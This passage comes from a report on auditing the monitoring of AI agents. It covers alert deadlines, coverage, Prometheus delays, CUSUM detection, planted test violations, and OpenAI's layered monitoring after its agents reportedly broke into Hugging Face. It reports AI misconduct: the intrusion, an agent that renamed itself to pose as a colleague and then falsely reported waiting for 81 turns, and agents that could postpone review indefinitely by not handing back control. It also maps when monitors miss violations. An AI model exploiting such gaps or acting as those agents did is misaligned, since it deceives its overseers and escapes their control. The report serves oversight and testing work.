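With 1,000 refunds a day at an average value of 50 euros, the additional loss is 2,000 euros a day. If the limit, B, is 10,000 euros, the time to harm is five days. The manager has to set B because it is a decision about how much loss the business can tolerate, and it can't be found in any log.

Sometimes the auditor can only estimate the time to harm as a wide range, such as two minutes to two hours. The auditor should then use two minutes, which in practice will often mean a block or a hold, until someone has evidence for a longer time. The shop can also lengthen the time to harm by limiting how many refunds an agent may issue in an hour. The estimate needs a date, because a new version of the agents may work several times faster, which would make the old deadline too long.

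### Rules that state a number and rules that don't

Regulation may set an organisation's deadline. In the EU, Article 16 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor trading in real time and to generate alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event". As with alert latency in this report, the clock starts at the event, not when software detects it. But it stops when the alert is generated, which may be some time before the alert reaches anyone. The regulation sets no numerical deadline for the response and requires only that remedial action be taken "as soon as possible". It also requires firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

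Five seconds is a legal maximum that isn't derived from the harm in each case. A faulty algorithm that sends 100 orders a second will have sent 500 by the time an alert appears at the five-second limit. For that reason, the regulation also requires controls that block certain orders before they reach the market, much as the shop has to block messages under R3. If a firm calculates that it needs an alert within two seconds, meeting the legal limit isn't enough to prevent the harm.

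UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed automatically while the driver does something else. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over, and it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car by itself. Those 10 seconds are time for the driver to respond, not a limit on how long the alert can take. For events the system can foresee, such as the end of a suitable stretch of road, the regulation effectively sets the alert's deadline by counting back from the event. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. According to the text published by MarkLines, an information service for the car industry, the car must also suspend whatever the driver is watching on its displays as soon as it makes the request, which should shorten the response. If the driver never responds,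 the car's ability to stop by itself limits the damage.

The EU's AI Act contains no such figures in its rules on oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must make it possible for people to detect anomalies and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems must monitor their operation. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend its use. The duties to inform and suspend begin when the organisation has reason to suspect a risk, which could be long after the onset.

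A good argument for leaving out a number is that the same law covers tools for sorting job applications and AI built into medical devices, and no single deadline would suit both. But a company and a regulator can then disagree about whether an alert after an hour was "effective" oversight, and there is nothing in the text to settle it. A written derivation of the deadline at least gives them something specific to argue about. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying both articles, and these might be more precise.

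These duties aren't in force yet because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Refund agents in an online shop probably don't count as high-risk, so the shop would need its own deadline for alerts even after 2027.

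### OpenAI's 30-minute target

AI developers have begun to set their own time targets. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a new monitoring procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text the model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring has "surfaced" the suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

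Unlike many oversight arrangements, the second half of this procedure calls for a pause when the teams are unsure, so a difficult case can't drag on for hours while the agents keep working. This caps the response time, though less firmly than the rule for cars does, because people still have to carry out the pause. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the teams are "required" to pause, while OpenAI's own word is "expected". An auditor would want to know which is correct, and what happens if nobody answers the page.

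A more serious problem with the first half is that the clock starts after the onset of the activity. Activity can be "surfaced" only after the monitoring has received it and, on the more natural reading, after a detector has flagged it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts the 30 minutes from the detection of the activity, whereas Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) counts them from when the activity reaches the monitoring system. The difference matters to anyone measuring the delay.

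Suppose that at 14:00 an agent begins to probe a system it has no permission to enter, and nothing flags it until 16:00. The alert goes out at 16:30 and the teams pause the agent at 17:00. Every step met its target, yet the agent had three hours. If X is the time between the start of the activity and the first flag, the agent can run for up to X + 60 minutes before it is paused, even when every step meets its target. The published target puts no limit on X, so it is not missed even if the monitoring never flags the activity.

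X may well be short for crude violations, since the detectors run at every token. It is probably longer for slow attempts, or for groups of agents whose individual actions look harmless. X also depends on which work the monitoring covers. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools. For models at or above the level of its Sol model, the new procedure covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. For the more capable Astra, it covers every use with tools.

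An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents shows how much a deadline's starting point can matter. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. If an agent broke a rule ten minutes into a six-hour session, a review that met this target could come six hours and 20 minutes after the violation began. In a five-minute session, the review would come at most 35 minutes after the violation began.

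Starting the clock at detection is practical because a company can measure the time from detection to alert for every case, every day, whereas it often learns the true onset only after an investigation. A target measured from detection helps the company check that investigators aren't falling behind. But the company needs a second target, measured from onset, which it can check with planted violations.

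OpenAI's target also leaves out what share of alerts must meet it and how long the harms take to occur. The same delay may be plenty for an agent that is slowly gaming its training and far too long for one that is copying stolen data. Without a time to harm for each kind of violation, nobody can tell from the 30-minute figure whether the alerts would come in time.

### How the Uber crash used up the time before the alert

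In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct a timeline of the last seconds before the crash.

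| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian for the first time and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the system mostly predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
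| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The same report contains enough data to work out a rough alert deadline. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. It would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, and at that speed it covered 21 metres in 1.1 seconds, so the operator had to brake at least 1.1 seconds before the impact to stop short of the pedestrian. The first detection came 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the time to harm, counted from that detection, was 5.6 − 1.1 = 4.5 seconds. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the automated system was disengaging. If she had needed three seconds again, the alert deadline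 would have been 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 seconds after the first detection, with no margin, but the alert came after 5.4 seconds.

One earlier response doesn't reliably show how fast she would have reacted in an emergency, and braking later or steering might still have reduced the harm. The car also couldn't sensibly have sounded an alert at 5.6 seconds, when it classified the pedestrian as a vehicle outside its path. But the gap between 1.5 and 5.4 seconds is too large for these uncertainties to explain.

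Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard or plan another path unless the operator took over first, but it gave her no signal to do so. Removing the suppression would have brought the alert forward only to 1.2 seconds before impact, a tenth of a second before a full stop became impossible. The system had taken 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds to recognise that there was an emergency. The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements every time it reclassified her, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

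The operator was supposed to be watching the road, so the alert wasn't meant to be the main safeguard. But she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the remaining protection was an alert that gave her 0.2 seconds to react. The investigators named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. They also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent as contributing factors.

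The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a collision warning and automatic emergency brake, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated how they would have performed, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving the operator 1.4 seconds to start braking in time to stop. That is less than half the time she had taken earlier in the trip. Without the operator's help, the automatic brake would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its cars so that Volvo's warning and brake stayed available while Uber's system was driving.

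## Tracing each violation to an alert and adding up the delays

In the design review, the auditor traces each violation on the shop's list on paper, from the evidence it leaves to the person who receives the alert, and adds up the delays. If the total exceeds the deadline calculated for that alert, the monitoring fails for that violation before anyone has run a test. The auditor needs the configuration files, the staff rota and some time with the people who built the monitoring, but no access to the running agents.

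### One row for each violation

The auditor records the design in a table with one row for each violation on the list. For the refund agents, it might look like this:

| Violation | Evidence recorded | Monitor | Alert route | Recipient | Hours covered | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, approval | Payment log and approval log | Fixed rule | Pager | Employee on shift | All | 7.5 minutes |
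| R1, hold | Payment log | None | None | None | None | No alert |
| R2 | Refund records of all agents | Rolling count per account | Email | Fraud analyst | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 | 62 hours |
| R3 | Recipients of outgoing emails, but not the contents | Mail filter that blocks unlisted recipients | Pager | Employee on shift | All | 1 minute for an unlisted recipient, no alert for forbidden data sent to a listed one |
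| R4 | Checks of refunds against the policy, with warehouse records added every night | Running score of bad refunds | Email | Manager who authorised the agents | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 | No fixed maximum |

The row for R1's hold is almost empty. Everyone at the shop assumed that the payment system holds each payout for 30 minutes, so nobody wrote a rule to check this. An alert about a missed hold couldn't stop a payout that has already gone out, but it would warn the shop that the 12-minute deadline for unapproved refunds is now too long.

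R2 has a good monitor, but its alerts go to a fraud analyst who works office hours. If an agent issues the fourth refund just after she leaves on Friday, she reads the email 62 hours later, but the money goes out after half an hour. A faster monitor wouldn't help. The shop could send these alerts to the employee on shift, or have the payment system extend the hold until the analyst is back.

For R3, the mail filter checks that each recipient is on the permitted list, but it doesn't check what the message contains. Suppose a courier is allowed to receive only customers' addresses, and an agent sends the courier a customer's whole order history. The courier is on the list, so the filter lets the message through and no one is alerted. Every column in R3's row is filled in, so the auditor can find this gap only by comparing the evidence with the definition of the violation.

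Each cell should name something another person can look up, such as a particular log, the text of a rule or a pager schedule. Entries like "AI monitoring" for the monitor or "the security team" for the recipient are too vague. The auditor should copy the entries from the configuration, since people tend to describe the system as they meant to build it.

It also helps the auditor to work backwards, taking every alert that reached the employee on shift last month and looking for its row in the table. The notices about late parcels have no row, because a late parcel breaks no rule on the list. They still matter to the audit because the same employee has to read them before she gets to the alert about an unapproved refund.

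### Four kinds of coverage

The monitoring team could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of refunds. That figure is workload coverage, the share of the agents' activity that reaches the monitoring. Evidence coverage is the share of violations that leave a trace in the records the monitor reads. Rule coverage is the share of listed violations that have a monitor, which is four out of five in the shop. Hours coverage is the share of the week in which an alert would reach someone who can act on it.

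For R2, workload, evidence and rule coverage are all complete, but the fraud analyst works only 50 of the week's 168 hours, so hours coverage is about 30%. If fourth refunds occur evenly over the week, about 70% of them produce no timely alert. That share would be higher if fraudsters noticed that the shop reacts slowly at weekends and took advantage of it. Averaging the four coverage figures would give about 82%, which would hide how often the rule fails.

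To find an upper limit on timely alerts, the auditor has to count violations instead of activity or hours. She needs the share of violations that occur in monitored work, the share that leave evidence, the share that have a monitor, and the share that happen when someone can receive the alert in time. The share with a timely alert can't exceed the lowest of these and may be well below it. Suppose 80% of a certain kind of violation leave evidence and 80% happen while someone is on duty. Then 80% can still produce a timely alert if the same violations fail both conditions, but only 60% can if different violations fail each one.

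Workload coverage can also mislead when violations cluster in unmonitored work. Suppose the monitoring doesn't cover the shop's gift card refunds. Workload coverage might drop only to 95%, but fraudsters like gift card refunds because these skip the hold, so half of all frauds might be in the missing 5%.

Even complete evidence is of little use if nothing acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in only 31% of all runs.

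The paper opens with an agent that needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the log showed the mistake, but nothing flagged it.

The flags that Wang and colleagues counted came from the agents, their tools or checks built into the system. A separate monitor might do better, and they include an independent judge, which would read the unused evidence, among the controls that could have reached most of the errors. Their percentages are rough, because an AI model annotated the runs and the researchers had human labels only to check where the errors began. Even so, they give an auditor reason not to treat an entry in the evidence column as a substitute for one in the monitor column.

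### Coverage claims in security products

People in computer security have more experience with coverage figures. Makers of software that looks for signs of an attack on a company's computers often advertise how much of MITRE ATT&CK it covers. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Each detection rule in the software is usually labelled with the technique it should detect, and a technique counts as covered if at least one rule has its label. In a 2020 survey of security professionals, 57% said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked.

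*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,251 rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. At the time, ATT&CK sorted 191 techniques under 14 goals, such as stealing passwords or moving to other machines on the network. Each product had rules for at least 13 of the 14 goals, but for only 48% to 55% of the techniques.

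Many of the rules detect events that the vendors rate as low or medium risk, and analysts are less likely to look into those alerts. With only the high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black publishes no risk scores, so Virkud and colleagues filtered its rules by severity, and coverage fell only from 55% to 46%. A vendor could therefore describe the same set of rules as covering nearly everything, about half or about a quarter, depending on what it counts.

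The number of rules behind each technique varied just as much. Around a tenth of the techniques had a single rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique. A coverage chart marks a technique as covered in either case. R3 would also count as covered in the shop's table, although its filter catches only messages to the wrong recipient.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, usually for good reason. For 21 of them, the known detection methods don't work well, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Thirteen target equipment the products don't run on, and eight involve third-party platforms, such as an attacker reading a company's social media pages. A vendor could fill these gaps with poor rules and advertise higher coverage, but its customers would get more false alarms and little protection. An auditor should prefer an empty cell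 with a stated reason, and some other safeguard for that violation, to a rule added just to complete the table.

Products with similar coverage may still detect different attacks. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, for which at least two products had dedicated rules. The vendors often gave different ATT&CK labels to rules for the same threat, and each label was defensible. The researchers conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks. They read the rules but didn't run attacks against the products, and the products' coverage may have changed since 2022. But a newer rule set could inflate its coverage figure in the same ways.

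### OpenAI's layers and the traffic they cover

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a much larger monitoring system than the shop's, with four layers of software followed by a human response. The company published it on 29 October, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, the incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running. A better monitor wouldn't have closed this gap in workload coverage.

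The later layers use more computing power. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small detectors that check the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. In Layer 1, another AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment.

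NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes two kinds of Layer 2 investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its isolated environment. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves further research, even if it isn't immediately dangerous. For sensitive workloads, Layer 3 then compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other system data before anyone gets an alert, so the evidence isn't limited to the agent's own record of its work.

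This monitoring takes a lot of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported OpenAI's August figure of "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computing a model does when it produces output, so monitoring a workload that needs 100 hours of computing would add about 20 more. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* notes that the figure isn't a share of all OpenAI's computing and that it varies considerably with the workload. The figure also predates the October description, so it may have changed.

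Layered monitoring saves money, but a violation that the first filter discards never reaches the better reviewers after it. If a cheap filter passes on 90% of violations and the next reviewer flags 95% of those, together they catch at most 85.5%. OpenAI sends a random sample of unflagged traffic to the next layer to look for such misses.

Not all traffic starts at Layer 0. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding them for results, go straight to Layer 1. So does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workloads also differ in whether and when an alert can page somebody. The following table combines the accounts in Diario TI and NDTV Profit:

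| Workload | Traffic monitored | When an alert can page OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | At any hour |
| Evaluations and other internal use | Every evaluation and every use with tools for models at Astra's level, and most workloads for other models above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Working hours |
| Internal Codex use | All traffic | Never, because paging is off |
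| Customers' use of the models with the most dangerous cyber capabilities | Use with tools, but not through the older Chat Completions interface | Not routinely, though the system can pause a conversation and send alerts to business customers |

Internal Codex use has complete workload coverage but no hours coverage. Someone may read the reports later, but until then they are log entries, not alerts. The evaluations are more worrying because the Hugging Face incident began there. OpenAI now monitors them, but if its paging works as Diario TI describes, a Friday-night alert about an evaluation could wait until Monday.

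OpenAI limits the hours because the monitoring raises too many false alarms to page people around the clock for every workload. That concern is sensible, but it means the false alarm rate determines which hours the company can cover. The company could also pause an agent automatically when nobody is on duty. Some critical alerts already trigger an automatic pause, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on one for critical alerts that nobody has dismissed within 30 minutes.

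An auditor would also ask which workloads "most workloads" leaves out. In the August account, complete coverage of training and evaluations with tools starts at GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the October account it starts only at Astra. A list of the workloads without monitoring would show whether the two accounts differ only in wording. Late alerts need not be disastrous if other safeguards work. OpenAI's November page *Managing frontier AI risk* names sandboxing and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring, so the auditor would have to test those as well.

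### Adding up the delays for R1

For unapproved refunds, suppose the shop uses Prometheus, a widely used open-source program that collects measurements from other software and checks them against rules. The payment system publishes the number of unapproved refunds above 500 euros that are waiting in the hold. The rule raises an alert if that number is above zero. With typical settings, the longest delays are as follows:

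| Step | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Prometheus collects the number from the payment system | 1 minute |
| Prometheus evaluates the rule | 1 minute |
| The condition has to stay true | 5 minutes |
| The alert waits in case others can go out with it | 0.5 minutes |
| Total | 7.5 minutes |

If an agent issues the refund at 14:00, just after Prometheus has collected the number, the next collection is at 14:01 and the next evaluation may be at 14:02. The condition must then stay true until 14:07, and the alert goes out half a minute later. The deadline is 14:12, so the design passes with 4.5 minutes to spare. Sending the message to a phone normally takes a few more seconds, which a live test will measure.

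A single refund is unlikely to have the longest delay at every step. On average, a refund waits half a minute for the collection and half a minute for the evaluation, and the total is 6.5 minutes. But if the worst case meets the deadline, the auditor doesn't need to know how the delays are distributed. If only the average met it, she would have to find out how often the total was too long.

The five-minute wait accounts for two-thirds of the total. Such a wait makes sense for a brief server overload that clears by itself, because nobody needs an alert about that. An unapproved refund doesn't clear by itself, so the shop could remove the wait and cut the worst case to 2.5 minutes.

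The wait can also prevent the alert. Suppose the rule counted the unapproved refunds that agents had issued in the last five minutes. After a single refund, the count could fall to zero just before the five-minute wait ended. Prometheus would then reset the wait and send no alert. The shop's rule avoids this because a refund stays in the hold for 30 minutes, but the two rules would look much the same on a dashboard.

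A refund that comes soon after another needs its own calculation. The program that sends Prometheus's alerts typically waits half a minute before reporting a new group of alerts. If another alert joins a group it has already reported, the program commonly waits up to five minutes before sending an update. The worst case is 1 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 12 minutes, which uses all the time allowed.

That calculation assumes that each refund raises its own alert. If the payment system publishes only a total, the second refund raises the total from one to two while the alert is already active, so it produces no new alert. The employee might cancel the refund she knows about and miss the other. The auditor can find this problem by reading the rule and checking what happens when the total is already above zero.

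### Monitors that wait for a session to end

A fixed rule can't tell whether a customer's story is plausible. The shop might therefore use an AI model that reads whole conversations, and it might run the model only on finished sessions, which is simpler and gives the model the full context. Suppose an agent issues an unapproved refund at the start of a session that lasts 25 minutes. If the model's verdict goes through the same alert chain, the worst-case delay is

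25 + 7.5 = 32.5 minutes

The design fails the 12-minute deadline even if the model takes no time to read the conversation. The alert came two and a half minutes after the money left.

With the same alert chain, the session has to end within 4.5 minutes of the refund (12 − 7.5). If refunds were equally likely at any point in a 25-minute session, only 18% would meet that condition. Agents probably issue most refunds towards the end of a conversation, so the real share may be higher. The auditor can check this in the payment log. Errors in general don't necessarily come late, though. In the runs Wang and colleagues studied, the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through.

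*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents was of this kind. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that a review started only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely. The worst-case delay for such a design has no upper limit, however quickly the monitor reads.

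By October, OpenAI had added another trigger for review. For frontier training and internal Codex use, NDTV Profit reports, the Layer 1 model reviews the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. This prevents a very long turn from escaping review, but it sets no limit in minutes. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, if paging is on. At that interval, an action just after one check could take 45 minutes to reach a person, plus the time the software needs to raise the initial alert. The Layer 0 probes can't shorten this delay because they don't run on these workloads.

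A 30-minute interval would be far too long for R1. With the existing alert chain, the interval between checks could be at most 4.5 minutes minus the time the model takes to read. Starting the review when an agent issues a refund above 500 euros would be simpler. The shop can also keep the fixed rule for missing approvals and use the model for violations that a rule can't detect, as long as the auditor gives each monitor its own row and sum.

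### How long a rising error rate stays hidden

R4 needs a different calculation because part of its delay depends on chance. A weekly report on the error rate, though easy to produce, could come seven days after the rise from 1% to 5%, and the manager's loss limit allows only five days. The shop can detect the rise sooner if it updates its estimate of the error rate after every refund.

Statisticians call this sequential change detection. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running score, which rises with each bad refund and falls slightly with each good one:

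Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + sₙ)

Here Sₙ is the score after refund n, and sₙ is the contribution of that refund. The contribution compares how likely the refund would be at each of the two rates:

- For a bad refund, sₙ = ln(0.05 / 0.01) ≈ 1.609
- For a good refund, sₙ = ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ −0.041

A bad refund is five times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 1%, so it counts strongly towards a change, while a good refund is only slightly less likely, so it counts weakly against one. The score never falls below zero, because a long run of good refunds could otherwise push it so low that the agents could make many mistakes before anyone noticed.

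The monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives faster alerts but more false ones. Setting the threshold to ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ refunds between false alarms while the rate is still 1%. For γ = 10,000, the threshold is about 9.21, and at 40 refunds an hour the manager gets a false alarm at most about once every ten days on average.

Once the rate is 5%, the score rises on average by

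KL = 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0413

per refund. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, a measure of how much evidence each refund provides that the rate has changed. The average delay is then roughly the threshold divided by the rise per refund:

ln(γ) / KL ≈ 9.21 / 0.0413 ≈ 223 refunds

At 40 refunds an hour, 223 refunds take about 5.6 hours. As a check, at a rate of 5%, about 11 of them would be bad and 212 good. The bad ones add about 18 to the score and the good ones subtract about 9, which brings it close to the threshold. With an average refund of 50 euros, the shop would lose about 446 euros more than usual in that time, far below the manager's limit of 10,000 euros.

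In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that, when γ is large, no method with the same rate of false alarms can have a substantially shorter average delay than this, if the delay is judged for the least favourable history before the change. For CUSUM, that history is one that leaves the score at zero when the rate rises. An auditor can use this bound to check a supplier's claims. If a supplier claims to detect this change after 50 refunds on average, with one false alarm in 10,000, either the claim is wrong or the product uses evidence other than the count of bad refunds.

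Reducing false alarms adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. If the shop raises γ to 100,000, false alarms come at most about once every 104 days, and the delay grows from 223 refunds to only 279, for a total of seven hours. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the same formula with γ = 10,000 gives a delay of about 2,350 refunds, or 59 hours.

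The approximation assumes that γ is large, that the shop knows both rates, that the change is sudden and that refunds go wrong independently of each other. If a trick spreads among customers, bad refunds will come in clusters and cause more false alarms than planned. If the rate rises gradually over several weeks, there is no single starting point for counting the 223 refunds. The result is also an average, and a small share of changes will take more than twice as long to detect.

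The calculation also assumes that somebody judges every refund correctly, which is the condition the shop is least likely to meet. Suppose an AI reviewer recognises 60% of the bad refunds and wrongly marks 2% of the good ones as bad. When the true share of bad refunds rises from 1% to 5%, the share it reports would rise only from about 2.6% to 4.9%, which is much harder to detect. Even if the shop recalculated the score for these shares, the average delay would be about 1,080 refunds, or 27 hours. If the shop instead had perfect judges who could check only a tenth of its refunds, collecting 223 judged refunds would take about 56 hours.

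The auditor still has to add the delays outside the formula. The warehouse records arrive once a night, so up to 24 hours can pass before anyone can judge a refund. If the alert then goes out on Friday evening, the manager reads it 62 hours later. With perfect judgements, these delays and the formula's delay total about 92 hours. The time to harm is 120 hours, which leaves 28 hours for the response and a margin. R4 can tolerate an email that waits over the weekend, but R2 can't. With the flawed AI reviewer, the total is about 113 hours, which leaves the manager seven hours to find the cause and stop the losses.

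## Planting violations and replaying past incidents

The total of 7.5 minutes for an unapproved refund is only as accurate as the files and descriptions it is based on. To find out whether the alert arrives, the auditor has to plant a violation in the running system and time what happens.

### Planting an unapproved refund

The auditor first picks a violation from the list, along with a day and an hour. For R1, she chooses a 620-euro refund without approval, on a Tuesday at 14:00. Later tests should include nights, weekends and the January sales, since the shop's claim covers those too.

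Next, she makes the violation harmless. The shop opens a customer account for the test, links it to one of the shop's own bank accounts, and orders a 620-euro lamp. If the refund goes out, the money only moves between the shop's accounts. Someone in the payments team will also cancel the refund at 14:25 if nobody else has. But the test still has to look like ordinary business. A refund of one cent wouldn't break R1, and the monitor may ignore an account named "test".

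The refund must enter the system before the first piece of evidence that the monitor reads. R1's rule reads a number from the payment system, so a script can issue the refund with an agent's login. If the monitor were an AI model that reads conversations, the auditor would have to give one agent altered instructions and play the customer herself, because a script leaves no conversation. As Mirto and colleagues point out, an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, so she may need several attempts to get the refund issued.

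She takes the onset time from the payment log and the alert's arrival time from the pager's delivery record. The two systems use different clocks, so she checks both against the same time server beforehand. If the payment system's clock ran two minutes fast, it would stamp a 14:00 refund as 14:02, and an alert that took 2.5 minutes would appear to have taken 30 seconds.

Only a few people should know about the test. The manager who authorised the agents has to approve it, and the payments team member has to know which refund to cancel. The employee on shift and the team that runs the monitor shouldn't know, because they might watch more closely than usual if they did. The manager keeps a dated note of the account and time, and can end the test with a phone call if somebody is about to report a fraud to the police.

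The auditor stops the clock when the alert reaches the employee's phone, not when the software sends it. She also checks that the alert names the planted refund. If there is no alert by 14:12, the monitoring has failed the test, but she keeps waiting because a late alert points to a different fault from no alert at all.

Afterwards, she takes the refund out of the shop's statistics. Nobody returned the lamp, so R4's monitor would otherwise count the refund as a bad one.

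### The alert that never came

On the Tuesday of the test, no alert has come by 14:12, and the payments team cancels the refund at 14:25. The employee on shift never hears about the refund.

The records in Prometheus show why. The payment system keeps each unapproved refund in one queue for four minutes, then in a second queue for the remaining 26 minutes of the 30-minute hold. It publishes only the length of the first queue, although according to its description it publishes the number of unapproved refunds in the whole hold. The published number rose to one at 14:00 and fell to zero at 14:04. The alert rule required it to stay above zero for five minutes, so Prometheus reset the wait when the number fell and sent no alert.

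A single unapproved refund could not have raised this alert, but several in quick succession could, because each new one would keep the first queue from emptying. If a faulty update had once made the agents issue dozens in an hour, the alert would have worked that day, and the team would have had good reason to trust it.

The shop removes the five-minute wait. The longest delay is now 2.5 minutes, which is shorter than the four minutes the refund spends in the first queue. When the auditor plants the refund again, the alert arrives within those four minutes.

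The published number is still misleading, and the fault would return if someone set Prometheus to collect it every five minutes. The payment system could count both queues instead, but then the first refund's alert would stay active for 30 minutes and could hide a second refund. After any such change, the auditor should therefore plant two refunds ten minutes apart.

In the design review, the auditor had correctly read the rule and added up the delays. Only someone who knew the payment system's code could have spotted the mistake on paper.

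### Injecting an event into the monitor

Skipping the refund and giving the monitor an invented event would be much easier. Prometheus comes with a tool for testing rules this way. A tester would enter a value of one for ten minutes, and the original rule would raise its alert after five minutes, as designed. R1 would pass because the invented data repeats the design's mistaken assumption that the number stays at one for as long as the refund is in the hold.

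Direct injection skips the steps before the monitor, so it can't show whether the agent's action leaves a record, whether that record reaches the monitor, or how long it takes to get there. The measured delay starts at the monitor instead of when the violation begins. If the tester sends the resulting alert to a test channel, the experiment also leaves out the alert's normal delivery.

According to Mirto and colleagues, such tests assume, as classical software testing does, that evidence about components and a limited set of tests of how they interact can support claims about the whole system. With AI agents, failures often come from how the planning, memory, tools, users and other agents work together, so Mirto and colleagues call for evidence from complete runs. The fault in R1 also came from how parts worked together, though it involved only ordinary software. The payment system and Prometheus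 each worked as its builders intended, but the people who connected them misunderstood the number that passed between them.

Injection is still a good way to check a rule's logic. The shop can run hundreds of invented refunds through the rule every time someone edits it, including amounts just above and below 500 euros. Injection also helps locate faults. If an injected event raises an alert and a planted refund doesn't, the problem is probably somewhere before the monitor.

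### Planting patterns, leaks and rates

To test R2, the auditor has four different agents each issue a refund to the same test account. She spreads the refunds over Monday and early Tuesday, within 24 hours, to check that the count doesn't restart at midnight. The first three should raise no alert. In July 2026, OpenAI said that when models work on their own for hours or days, checks on individual actions are no longer enough to track the intent of the whole sequence. A planted violation may therefore have to be a sequence in which each step looks acceptable.

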